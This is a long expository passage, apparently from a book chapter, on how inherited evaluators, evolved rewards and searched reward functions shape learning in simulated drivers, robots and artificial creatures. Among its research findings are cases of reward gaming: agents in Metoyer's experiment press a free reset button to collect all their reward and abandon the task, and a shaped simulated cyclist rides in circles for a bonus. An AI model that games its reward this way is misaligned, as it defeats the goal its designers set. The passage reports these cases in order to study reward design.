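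They give the example of a driver who wants to overtake a car on a highway, with another car in the passing lane and a third parked at the roadside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan that considers only the car ahead has an expected reward of 60, because the driver might hit the one in the passing lane. Considering both moving cars raises this to 90, and adding the parked car doesn't change it. Subtracting one point per object considered gives 59, 88 and 87, so the best construal contains the two moving cars.

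Banerjee and colleagues add biases that people might have learned from experience. A driver from North Dakota might notice ice by default, while one from southern California might overlook it. Each bias is a number that makes a driver more likely to include a type of object if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. If including an ice patch is worth 5 points after subtracting the mental effort, an unbiased driver includes it with odds of about 148 to 1. A bias of −10 for ice lowers that value to −5, which changes the odds to about 1 to 148.

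The researchers then simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and inferred each driver's biases by finding the ones that made its routes most likely. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars less accurately. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car, so even those with a bias against noticing parked cars often had good reason to take them into account, which made their routes weaker evidence of the bias.

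A driver who crosses an ice patch may not have noticed it, or may enjoy sliding. Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring a reward function from behaviour, usually assumes that the person sees everything relevant and acts nearly optimally. Banerjee and colleagues tested this method on 100 routes from a simulated driver that tended to ignore ice, and let it explain them with an extra reward for driving on ice between cones. This reward reproduced the effects of inattention poorly. The resulting driver behaved more randomly, sometimes failed to reach the goal and mostly used only one of the two icy routes that the original driver had used about equally.

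The method also worked in ten more realistic scenes based on recordings of real traffic. It recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. In these scenes the biases concerned how other vehicles were moving. However, the simulated drivers chose what to attend to in exactly the way the method assumed, which made the task much easier than it would be with people. Each driver also kept the same construal for a whole trip, whereas a real driver can suddenly notice a child by the road. The researchers also assumed they knew what each driver found rewarding. With a real driver, they would have to estimate values and attention together, and either could explain some routes.

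## Robots and simulated creatures with inherited evaluators

Researchers can build values into a robot, whereas they have to infer a driver's values from the driver's routes. They can also record every connection in the robot's simulated brain that changes as it learns. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and his colleagues did this with a series of robots named after Charles Darwin. Each robot had a built-in "value system", an evaluator that responded to certain sensations and directed learning.

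### Robots that taste metal blocks

Edelman's *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* describes Darwin VII, a mobile robot with a camera, two microphones and a gripper. It explored an area containing steel blocks painted with stripes or blobs. When it gripped a block, a sensor measured how well the metal conducted electricity, and this served as the robot's sense of taste. The researchers arbitrarily made high conductance taste good and low conductance taste bad. The striped blocks had high conductance and the ones with blobs had low.

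At first, only taste triggered the robot's two innate responses, one appetitive and one aversive. After about ten encounters with the blocks, seeing them was enough. The robot then gripped striped blocks and backed away from those with blobs more than 90% of the time. It could relearn after the researchers swapped the tastes. The robot learned the value of stripes from the innate value of conductance, much as a child who innately likes sugar learns to like its wrapper.

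Another robot, Darwin X, had a value system that responded to an infrared detector, which could sense a hidden platform only when the robot was directly over it. After eight to ten trips past coloured markers on the walls, Darwin X could go straight to the platform from any starting point.

*Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior* (Sporns, 2001) describes how value spread from taste to sight in Darwin V, another of these robots. A taste activated the value system, whose signal changed the connections between the robot's visual and motor neurons, so the robot learned which movements to make when it saw each pattern. Meanwhile, the connections from its visual neurons to the value system changed, so a pattern could eventually trigger the value signal without a taste.

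This second change let value pass to earlier cues, as it passed from the rustle of the wrapper to the creak of the cupboard. If a sound regularly came before the sight of a bad-tasting block, Darwin V learned to reject the block first by sight and then by sound alone. When the researchers prevented sights from triggering the value system, value no longer passed to earlier cues, and the robot's learned aversions quickly faded. They probably faded because a robot that avoids bad blocks stops tasting them, and nothing then maintains the aversion unless the sight of a block can produce a value signal.

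### Judgements that depend on behaviour

Edelman's designs separate the part of the brain that judges from the parts that act. Rohde and Di Paolo, in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, argue that this may misdescribe how an agent judges its situation. They simulated a two-wheeled robot with two light sensors that detected whether a light was in view but not its distance. An automatic search selected robots that both approached lights and produced a number that tracked how close they were.

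One successful robot used a simple rule. The rule's output was about 0 if the robot saw no light or saw light only on the right, 0.5 if both sensors saw the light, and 0.8 if only the left one did. The rule worked because of how this robot moved, although light on the left is not generally closer than light on the right. The robot turned right until its left sensor found the light, approached, and then circled the light anticlockwise, so only its left sensor could see the light once it had arrived.

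The researchers then fixed this rule and used the number to guide changes in the connections between the sensors and the wheels. After 50 generations, the robot avoided the light. The rule favoured any behaviour that kept the light in view of the left sensor alone, and the robot could now do this without being close to the light. Rohde and Di Paolo call this "semantic drift".

This is a problem for an evaluator whose accuracy depends on the agent's current habits. It matters less for Darwin VII, because a block has the same conductance however the robot approaches it. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that designers can fix the meaning of a value signal in a sufficiently controlled experiment. But they object that animals' bodies keep changing, and that a rigid evaluator cannot produce new values. Darwin V is a partial counterexample to the second objection, because sights and sounds gained value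 for it, though only because they led to a taste.

Another, simpler cause of the drift is that the search selected the number for tracking distance while the robot behaved in one particular way, and never tested whether it was a good guide to learning. In nature, selection would act against a bad guide, because an animal whose evaluator taught it to avoid food would leave few offspring.

### Creatures that inherit their goals

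In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn if natural selection was the only feedback. They simulated creatures that moved around a grid containing food, predators and hiding places. Creatures died if they ran out of energy, and predators could also kill them. A creature that stored enough energy could reproduce by copying itself with small mutations or by combining its genes with a neighbour's.

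Each creature had two small neural networks. Its action network chose which way to move, and its evaluation network rated how good its situation was. It inherited the weights (the strengths of the connections) of both networks, but only the action network changed during its life. After each move, the creature compared its new rating with the previous one:

reinforcement = E(new situation) − E(previous situation)

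Here E is the output of the evaluation network. Suppose a creature inherits a network that rates being two squares from a plant at 0.5 and being next to it at 0.6. A step towards the plant then produces a reinforcement of 0.1, which makes the creature more likely to repeat that step in the same situation. A step away produces −0.1 and makes that move less likely. This is the same calculation as the prediction error in the temporal-difference equation when no reward arrives and γ is 1, but the creature inherits its ratings instead of learning them.

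Ackley and Littman did not score the creatures, but an evaluation network that rated predators highly would still tend to disappear from the population, because its owners would learn to approach predators and die. Offspring inherited only the weights their parent had been born with, so whatever the action network learned was lost when its owner died.

*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) reports that populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longest before dying out. Those that could only learn lasted almost as long, and those that could only evolve died out far sooner. The success of learning alone is surprising, because without evolution a creature can have a good evaluation network only by luck.

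The original paper reported no statistical tests and left out details needed to replicate its experiment. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) therefore rebuilt the simulated world as closely as they could and ran 4,000 trials of each version, with each trial lasting up to 2,000 steps.

| Creatures | Average survival of the population | Populations alive after 2,000 steps |
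|---|---|---|
| Learn and evolve | 1,075.5 steps | 12.0% |
| Learn only | 1,014.6 steps | 8.7% |
| Neither learn nor evolve | 905.4 steps | 3.3% |
| Move at random | 863.8 steps | 3.3% |
| Evolve only | 836.9 steps | 2.3% |

Among the network-controlled versions, the best two and the worst match the original ranking. But evolution added only 6% to the survival of creatures that could learn, and creatures that could only evolve did worse than those that moved at random. The short trials probably put evolution at a disadvantage, because it needs many generations to improve a population.

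The structure of the creatures' brains also affected how long they survived. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo tested replacing the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules. Creatures that used these rules and could learn but not evolve survived for 1,149.1 steps on average, longer than the neural-network creatures that could do both.

### The Baldwin effect

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could influence evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive and reproduce more often. But learning takes time and can go wrong, so descendants born closer to the right behaviour have an advantage. If the environment stays stable, this process, now called the Baldwin effect, can eventually produce animals born with a behaviour that their ancestors had to learn.

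Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in 1987 with a simple simulation. Each individual had 20 connections, and only one exact pattern of present and absent connections improved its fitness. The individual's genes could fix each connection as present or absent, or leave it open. The individual then had 1,000 attempts to guess the settings of its open connections, and the sooner it found the pattern, the higher its fitness.

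If genes fix all 20 connections, there are 1,048,576 possible patterns, and an individual with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none. If ten are correctly fixed and ten are open, each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and the individual has about a 62% chance of finding the pattern in its lifetime. With 15 open connections the chance is only 3%, and with five the individual needs 32 guesses on average. Learning therefore makes each additional correct gene useful, so selection can move the population towards the answer step by step. In the simulation, evolution produced individuals with every connection correctly fixed only when learning was possible.

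*Learning and Evolution*, by Nolfi and Floreano, discusses simulations by Giles Mayley in which learned behaviour was more likely to become inborn when the process of learning reduced an individual's fitness, and when individuals with similar genes also behaved similarly. Mitchell and Forrest add that if a behaviour is too easy to learn, there is little evolutionary pressure for it to become inborn.

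Programmers can also break the biological rule against inheriting learned traits and let parents pass what they have learned directly to their offspring. Nolfi and Floreano report that Ackley and Littman found this far more effective in a stable environment, and that two other researchers found it much less effective in a changing one. Knowledge that helped a parent can mislead its offspring if the environment has changed.

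### Inherited goals that stop mattering

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation determined when an individual had found the right pattern, whereas Ackley and Littman's creatures had to rely on inherited goals. Ackley and Littman continued the simulation of one well-adapted population far beyond its original limit, to more than three million steps, which showed what can happen to such goals over a very long time.

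They inferred which genes mattered from how much these varied between creatures. Harmful mutations in an important gene reduce survival, so the gene stays similar across the population, whereas mutations in an unimportant one can accumulate. Mitchell and Forrest report that early in the run, the genes that made creatures value being near food varied little, while those that set their initial behaviour around food varied more. At this stage, creatures probably had to learn to approach food, so they needed to value being near it.

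Later the pattern reversed, as the genes for approaching food became more uniform and those for rating food highly became more variable. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as the Baldwin effect. Creatures that approach food from birth no longer need an evaluation network to teach them to.

A creature could then inherit a poor evaluation network and still do well, because its inborn behaviour protected it from the consequences. Ackley and Littman called this "shielding". A creature might rate food as bad but eat enough to reproduce before learning changed its behaviour. If the environment changed and its descendants had to learn again, they would learn the wrong things from such an evaluator.

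This is a case study of one population, and Mitchell and Forrest caution that researchers had not fully analysed the effect or measured its strength. Even so, the reversal in the genes is a reason not to assume that every inherited value is still useful, because selection keeps an evaluator accurate only while the animal's survival depends on learning from it.

### Three abstract worlds

Ackley and Littman's creatures could sense their own health and energy, which gave the evaluation network a lot of information about their chances of survival. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) tested whether useful evaluators could evolve without such obvious clues. They considered an inherited evaluator necessary because a learned evaluator needs another evaluator to guide its learning.

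Their creatures lived in worlds with 16 situations, numbered from 0 to 15, and four possible actions. A creature sensed its situation as a four-digit binary number, such as 0011 for situation 3. Each action led to a new situation, which added 1, 0 or −1 to the creature's fitness.

| World | Effect of an action | Fitness of the new situation |
|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | Changes one binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 | +1 if it has two 1s, −1 if it has three or four, otherwise 0 |
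| Mod-inc | Adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the number | The remainder after dividing the number by 3, minus 1 |
| Small-world | Adds 1, 2 or 3, depending on both the action and the present situation | After dividing by 4: +1 if the remainder is 0, −1 if it is 1, otherwise 0 |

Numbers wrapped around from 15 to 0. From situation 3 in small-world, two of the actions led to situation 4, which was worth 1. The others led to situation 5, worth −1, or situation 6, worth 0.

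In the simplest design that could learn, a creature inherited an action network and an evaluator, as in Ackley and Littman's simulation. If the evaluator rated the situation after an action above 0.5, the creature became more likely to repeat that action, and otherwise it became less likely to. The creatures received no information about fitness, so learning could help only if evolution had produced a suitable evaluator.

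Batali and Grundy ran each simulation ten times with 60 creatures. They compared these learners with creatures whose behaviour was entirely inborn. After 200 generations, the average fitness per action was:

| World | Inborn behaviour only | Learning, 100 rounds | Learning, 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.685 | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Mod-inc | 0.447 | 0.461 | 0.499 |
| Small-world | 0.441 | 0.576 | 0.632 |

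In each round, a learner met every situation once. Its score included the mistakes it made while learning, so it could end up behaving as well as a creature with good inborn behaviour and still have a lower average score. Learning clearly helped only in small-world. The small gains in mod-inc were not statistically significant.

Batali and Grundy explain this by how the problem divides in each world. A creature that cannot learn must evolve the right action for each situation, which means combining the effects of actions with the fitness of situations. A creature that learns only needs an evaluator that reflects which situations are good, and it can discover for itself how to reach them. In small-world, the rules for the effects of actions and for the fitness of situations are each fairly simple but difficult to combine, so dividing the task helps. A good evaluator was harder to evolve in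 the other worlds. The correlation between the evaluator's ratings and true fitness reached just over 0.7 in small-world, but only about 0.4 in mod-inc and 0.25 in count-flip.

The benefit also depended on the design of the creature. In a second design, creatures learned to predict how the evaluator would rate the result of each action. Learning did not significantly improve their performance, even in small-world. In a third, creatures learned to predict the next situation, and the evaluator rated that prediction. These creatures resemble the salt-starved rat, which expected a salty taste and valued it by an apparently innate rule. With this design, learning did help in small-world if the creatures had 500 rounds.

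The Baldwin effect also appeared in small-world. The first generation did not improve with learning, because its evaluators were essentially random. By generation 20, the creatures improved during their lives. By generation 400 of the second design, creatures were better at birth than those of generation 20 were after 100 rounds of learning.

### Useful distortions

Even successful evaluators did not match true fitness exactly. When Batali and Grundy examined individual creatures, they found systematic distortions that often made good behaviour more likely, so the correlation of 0.7 may not be due only to unfinished evolution. They suggest that these distortions exploited regularities in the world, made its important features easier to learn, or favoured a successful strategy. The newly hatched chick's attraction to anything with a head and neck is similarly inaccurate but useful.

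During their lives, creatures of the third design trained their predictions on what actually happened after each action. Over the generations, these predictions became slightly less accurate while the creatures' behaviour improved. Batali and Grundy found that the errors helped guide the creatures towards good actions. An agent can therefore benefit from inaccurate predictions, provided the errors fit well with its evaluator.

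### Inheriting behaviour as well as goals

A creature's inherited starting weights determine what it does before it has learned anything, while its inherited evaluator determines which behaviour learning will strengthen. If a creature starts out approaching plants but its evaluator rates them as bad, it can learn to stop.

To separate the effects of inherited evaluators from those of inherited behaviour, Batali and Grundy repeated some simulations with random weights in every newborn's learning network. Creatures could still inherit an evaluator, but no useful behaviour. In the simplest design, the evaluators became about as accurate as before, but fitness was significantly lower, so accurate evaluators did not fully make up for having to learn all behaviour from scratch.

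In the second design, fitness fell further, but the evaluators became more accurate than when creatures inherited their behaviour. This supports the idea of shielding. Creatures with no inborn skills depend more on their evaluators, so selection acts more strongly on the evaluators.

### Rewards shaped by birth and death

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) also gave every newborn random behaviour, but simulated a much more physical world. Their creatures were discs that moved by pushing with the left and right sides of their bodies. They gained energy from food and used it by living and moving. Those with more energy were less likely to die and more likely to reproduce. The risk of death also increased with age.

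Each creature inherited two numbers from its parent, with small random changes. One was a weight for food and the other a weight for movement. At each step, its reward was:

reward = (food weight × food eaten) + (0.01 × movement weight × force of movement)

The creatures used reinforcement learning to collect as much of this reward as they could. Selection favoured a reward function only if learning from it helped creatures survive and reproduce.

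The weights started close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, nearly all the food weights in each of five runs were positive, and most were above 4, out of a maximum of 10. The creatures had therefore evolved to find food rewarding, although nobody had specified that they should.

This happened much less when food was easy to find. In a smaller world with the same food supply, creatures ate about four and a half times as much per step, and their food weights rarely became large. When food always appeared near the centre of the world, almost no consistent preferences evolved. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that where a creature was born may have mattered more in that case than what it found rewarding. In other simulations, which included poor or poisonous food, the weights for these less important foods evolved less consistently than the weights for normal food.

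*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes another simulation without a separate measure of success. The self-replenishing population kept adapting its rewards, and therefore its behaviour, as conditions changed.

The results for movement were less expected. Moving uses energy, so Kanagawa and Doya had predicted a small negative weight, similar to fatigue. A small negative weight evolved in three of the five runs, but large positive weights evolved in the other two. For example, a creature with a movement weight of 1 that pushes with a force of 70 would get a reward of 0.7 at every step, so six steps would give it more reward than a meal with a food weight of 4.

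Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for moving helps newborns, which have not yet learned that food is rewarding and might otherwise stay still. The same reward could make an experienced creature waste energy. When the main food source moved around the world, the reward weights for movement were mostly negative in all five runs, so the positive ones were not inevitable. The simulated creatures had to keep the same weights for life, whereas people's innate liking for very sweet drinks weakens during adolescence. Kanagawa and Doya suggest letting rewards change between childhood and adulthood in future simulations.

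## Reward functions found by search

Kanagawa and Doya let births and deaths select their creatures' reward functions. Researchers can also search directly, by listing many candidate reward functions, giving each one to new learners and keeping the one whose learners do best. Singh and colleagues did this in two small simulated worlds. In both, the best function rewarded the agent for things that added nothing to its fitness.

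### The optimal reward problem

The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function that leads a given learner to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} 𝔼[F(h)], with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

A is the learner, including its learning method and settings. R is the set of candidate reward functions, and r is one of them. P is the range of environments and their probabilities, and M is one environment drawn from it (~ means "drawn from"). The history h is everything that happens while A lives in M and learns from r. The fitness function F turns that history into a number, such as the number of meals. 𝔼 is the average over environments and chance events, and arg max picks the r with the highest average, which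 is the optimal reward function, r*.

One search therefore takes place inside another. In the inner search, the learner looks for behaviour that earns reward during its life, without access to F. The outer search compares the fitness of whole lives. If R includes a reward function that copies fitness, r* must do at least as well by definition, but only experiments can show whether it does much better.

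### A thirsty agent cannot eat

The first world was a 6-by-6 grid, and barriers with gaps in them divided it into four rooms. The researchers put food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and left them there for the agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

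The agents used Q-learning, a relative of the temporal-difference method that estimates a value for each action in each situation. They usually took the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and thirst but not on where the agent was. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
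| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The difference between 1.0 and 0.5 probably matters little, even though the 1.0 seems to reward a fed agent for being thirsty. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, so it receives 1.0 only if thirst happens to return just after a meal, which it cannot control. The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row has more influence on what it learns.

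In that row, the agent's reward is 0.04 lower on each step when it is thirsty. Without this penalty, drinking doesn't immediately change the reward, so to discover that water is useful, the agent has to drink, find the food before thirst returns, and eat. An agent that wanders for 50 steps after a drink has about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of still not being thirsty. With the penalty, a drink immediately raises the reward from −0.05 to −0.01, so the agent can learn to seek water before it has connected water with food.

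Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Suppose that a trip to the food means ten thirsty steps before the agent can drink again. At 0.04 per step, the extra penalties add up to 0.4, which is less than the reward for one meal. At 0.4 per step, they add up to 4, which cancels the reward for eight meals at 0.5 each, so the agent would get more reward by staying near the water. Some of the reward functions had this effect, and their agents were thirsty far less often than the best agent but ate too little. If the penalty is tiny, the agent has little reason to look for water.

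Both values for hunger are negative, which also helps. The agent's estimates start close to zero, so an action that has brought slightly negative rewards looks worse than one it has never tried. This pushes the agent to explore. A reward function that gave a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise did very poorly, and Singh and colleagues suspect that it did so because it lacked this push.

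The reward function still left a lot for the agent to learn. Food and water could occupy the corners in 12 different arrangements, and the table contained no information about which one the agent was in. The agent had to learn the two locations and the route between them, and it ended up going back and forth. The search could build in the usefulness of water, because that was the same in every environment, but not its location.

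### Opening boxes before there is food

In the second world, two boxes stood in corners of the same grid. Opening a closed box left it half-open for one step. The agent could eat any food inside only during that step, before the food escaped. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal added 1 to fitness.

In the "constant" condition, closed boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the "step" condition, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so nothing the agent did during that time could raise its fitness. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions and found these to be the best:

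| Situation | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

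In both conditions, a hungry agent got its highest reward when a box was half-open. In the step condition this reward was still a penalty, but it was smaller than the others, which was enough to make agents keep opening boxes during the first half of their lives, when there was no food. When food appeared at step 10,000, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and they ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the best fitness-based reward only began learning at that point that opening boxes leads to food.

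The best agents also learned to run between the boxes and eat from both. An open box stays open for ten steps on average, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter. The fitness-based agents mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

Psychologists would call the box-opening intrinsically motivated, meaning the agent does it for its own sake and not for a separate reward. The term goes back to Harry Harlow, who in 1950 described monkeys that worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without a food reward. In other experiments, hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Unlike a learned reward, the opportunity to explore keeps its appeal even if no other reward follows it.

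Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. In the box world, eating is closely tied to fitness and opening an empty box only remotely, but the same search produced rewards for both. They compare sex and childhood play in the same way, since both merely predict reproductive success. This is a good account of where the two kinds of motivation could come from, but it is less useful to a psychologist asking whether a particular child is drawing for fun or for praise, because that depends on what the child has learned.

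### Rewards that make up for the learner's limits

An agent can achieve higher fitness when it is rewarded for something other than fitness. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, attributes this to the learner's limits. An agent may have too little time, memory or foresight to get the most fitness out of a reward that copies fitness, and a different reward can compensate for those limits.

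Sorg's clearest example is a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg varied the length of the agent's life and searched for the best reward function for each length.

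For lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly rewarded eating worms and punished eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences. An agent could learn to fish in that time but would not have long enough left to benefit. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best function rewarded eating fish and punished eating worms, which stopped the agent from eating its bait. Agents rewarded according to the designer's preferences did not do better by fishing until lives reached about 40,000 steps.

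An agent with limited memory needs a different reward. Singh and colleagues simulated an agent in three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors. The agent could not see worms from a distance. It also did not remember where it had just looked, so its model of the world kept predicting food in places it had found empty.

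An agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, and ate an average of 1.086 worms in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 60.51. With the best reward function, the agent ate 408.70. This function added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. The bonus is 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after 100, so the agent keeps returning to places and actions it hasn't tried recently. The bonus had a weight of 0.989, and eating had a weight of 0.147.

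Designers sometimes use extra rewards as temporary hints, a practice called reward shaping. But in one experiment Sorg describes, a simulated cyclist rode in circles because it received a bonus for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away. Later researchers worked out which bonuses leave the best long-run behaviour unchanged. These bonuses speed up learning, but their influence disappears as the agent learns. The agent in the corridors needs a lasting bonus because its memory never improves.

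### What an unlimited learner would need

If Sorg is right, the advantage of a special reward should shrink as the learner improves. He tested this in the corridors with an agent that could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching the worm never required planning more than eight steps ahead. With no planning, the agent moved at random and the reward made no difference. At intermediate depths, the exploration bonus helped, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. At a depth of eight or more, no reward function beat a plain reward for eating.

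Sorg also ran the hidden-worm experiment again with lifetimes of 200,000 steps and added an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked.

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Poor memory, rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Poor memory, best reward function | 74.5 |
| Good memory | 115.3 |

The bonus made up for much of what the agent lacked, but a better memory was worth more.

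An unlimited learner in the hungry-thirsty world would likewise need only a reward for eating. It could work out that drinking makes eating possible, and how much searching for water was worthwhile. A long life alone would not quite make this reward sufficient. Ordinary Q-learning would eventually find the best behaviour from fitness alone, but the meals it missed while learning would still lower its total fitness.

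Part of Sorg's claim is true by definition, because his "unbounded" agent is the best possible agent and no reward can improve it. The informative results are how much a better reward helps limited agents and how this gain disappears as they plan more deeply. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar argument about how people evolved. If we fully understood the world, a single desire to have as many descendants as possible would serve us better than separate desires for food and sex. Because we don't, it works better for these intermediate things to be rewarding.

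This idea has been applied to fear of snakes, which often persists even after someone explains that the snake is harmless. People can mistake a dangerous snake for a harmless one, and they may not survive to learn from the mistake. A general fear of snakes compensates for this weakness. This would also explain why monkeys learn to fear snakes so readily, although the argument shows only that such a bias could be useful, not that it evolved for this reason.

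### Rewards in unfamiliar tasks

A reward that compensates for a learner's weakness should help wherever that weakness causes trouble. Sorg found this with an agent whose model of the world was flawed in two grids. In one, the agent could not tell apart two squares in a dark room. In the other, it did not take into account that a fan always blew away from the food. The best rewards in both grids penalised visits to places where the agent's predictions were poor. In the fan grid, the reward found in the dark-room grid produced 78.2 meals per 1,000 steps, compared with 80.6 for the reward found in the fan grid itself and 33.5 for a reward only for eating.

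Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran a more demanding test with neural-network learners in small grids of rooms, keys and doors. Each candidate reward consisted of four needs, which the agent could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door or box. Each need had a weight, an amount by which an event relieved it, and a rate at which it grew back. The search therefore had 12 numbers to set. The reward at each step was the fall in the total drive:

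reward = V(before) − V(after), where V = Σ w × h²

Here h is the level of a need, from 0 to 1, w is its weight, and Σ sums over the four needs. Every need started at 0.5. In the reward function that the main search selected, the need to pick things up had a weight of 0.632. The first pickup reduced that need to zero, which gave a reward of 0.632 × 0.25, or about 0.16. The need never grew back, so later pickups gave no reward. The needs to drop and open things worked the same way, and only the need for new views grew back.

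Metoyer registered his tests publicly before running the search. He selected the reward on two tasks and then tested it on a third, in which the agent had to fetch a key from a side room and unlock another door. The score is the average success rate over all of training, with 20 learners for each reward.

| Reward, in addition to success at the task | Score on the new task | Learners that solved it |
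|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best of 120 random candidates | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Main search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed for keys and locked doors | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The searched reward clearly transferred, but it was no substitute for knowing what mattered in the new task. Metoyer suggests, though he did not test this, that the agent may have received its only door reward for the first door it opened, before it reached the locked one. But on one of the two original tasks, where the hand-designed reward responded to any pickup or door, it scored 0.073 and the searched reward scored 0.349.

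The more sophisticated search was not clearly worthwhile either, because its reward was not significantly better than the best random candidate on the original tasks. Metoyer thinks a few simple choices mattered most, such as giving pickups a positive weight and not letting the need for them grow back. If there were four such choices, each with two equally likely options, about one in 16 random candidates would have the right option for all four.

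### A free reset action

Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with an additional action that set all four needs to zero. This action carried no penalty and had no effect on the keys or doors. The score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of learners that solved the task from 20 to 4. Agents with no extra reward had scored 0.286 on this task, though in a separate set of runs.

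The formula shows why the action was so attractive. At the start of an episode, the four needs together are worth about 0.64, the most an agent can earn from them in the whole episode, and a single press earns all of it. The needs for picking up, dropping and opening then stay at zero, so the agent gets no further encouragement to handle the key or the door.

Late in training, these agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions. Their behaviour also remained much more random than that of agents without the reset. They seem to have lost the guidance the reward had provided, more than they became fixated on the button.

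The search could not have prevented this, because no candidate encountered a reset. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for selection. He tested only one task and one searched reward, and the reset carried no penalty. A reset with a penalty might do less damage. A hand-designed reward in his earlier work failed in a similar way, so the problem is not limited to searched rewards. Calorie-free sweeteners are a mild example of the same problem in people.

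### General-purpose curiosity

Some researchers hope to find one reward that works almost anywhere, so that they don't have to search for a separate one for each set of environments. Belikov (2026) reviews several candidates in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. He calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from its own observations. Singh and colleagues called their agent's thirst penalty extrinsic, but it would be intrinsic by Belikov's definition because the agent could sense its own thirst.

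One candidate reward is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. In a grid where four actions lead to four different squares, empowerment is 2 bits. If the actions lead to only two different squares, it is 1 bit. An agent with this reward would avoid dead ends, but it could stay forever in a small area with many options.

Belikov proposes an environment with limited resources, where such habits would be unsustainable. This would restore some of the pressure that fitness exerted in the earlier experiments. He also proposes experiments with networks of agents that each have their own intrinsic reward, and with an agent that learns to control its movements before it pursues goals. These are still plans, so it is not yet known whether general-purpose rewards can lead to increasingly complex behaviour.

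### Searching for programs and learning rules

Other recent methods search for reward functions written as computer programs. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for a program that scores how interesting a new mathematical concept or statement is. The agent receives the score as an immediate reward, while the search evaluates the program by a longer-term reward. This is the optimal reward problem applied to mathematics. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), a language model combines and modifies programs that assign rewards to an agent learning to imitate an expert. The search favours programs whose agents behave most like the expert after training.

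A search can also leave the reward alone and improve the learner, changing A in the formula instead of r. Oh (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reported a learning rule that a search had discovered in toy environments. The rule used its own alternative to value functions and still worked moderately well on Atari video games. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), the rule from a later system, DiscoRL, matched or surpassed human-designed rules on Atari and two other sets of games. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, found that this rule's internal predictions identified upcoming events such as large rewards.

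On Sorg's account, a better learning rule should reduce the need for a specially designed reward, because it removes some of the limits that the reward has to make up for. None of these studies tests that directly. Discovering a rule also takes a lot of experience. *GREMLIN* (2026) puts the figure for one version of DiscoRL at about 34.2 billion steps, and describes a smaller search that used 224.8 million, roughly 150 times fewer.

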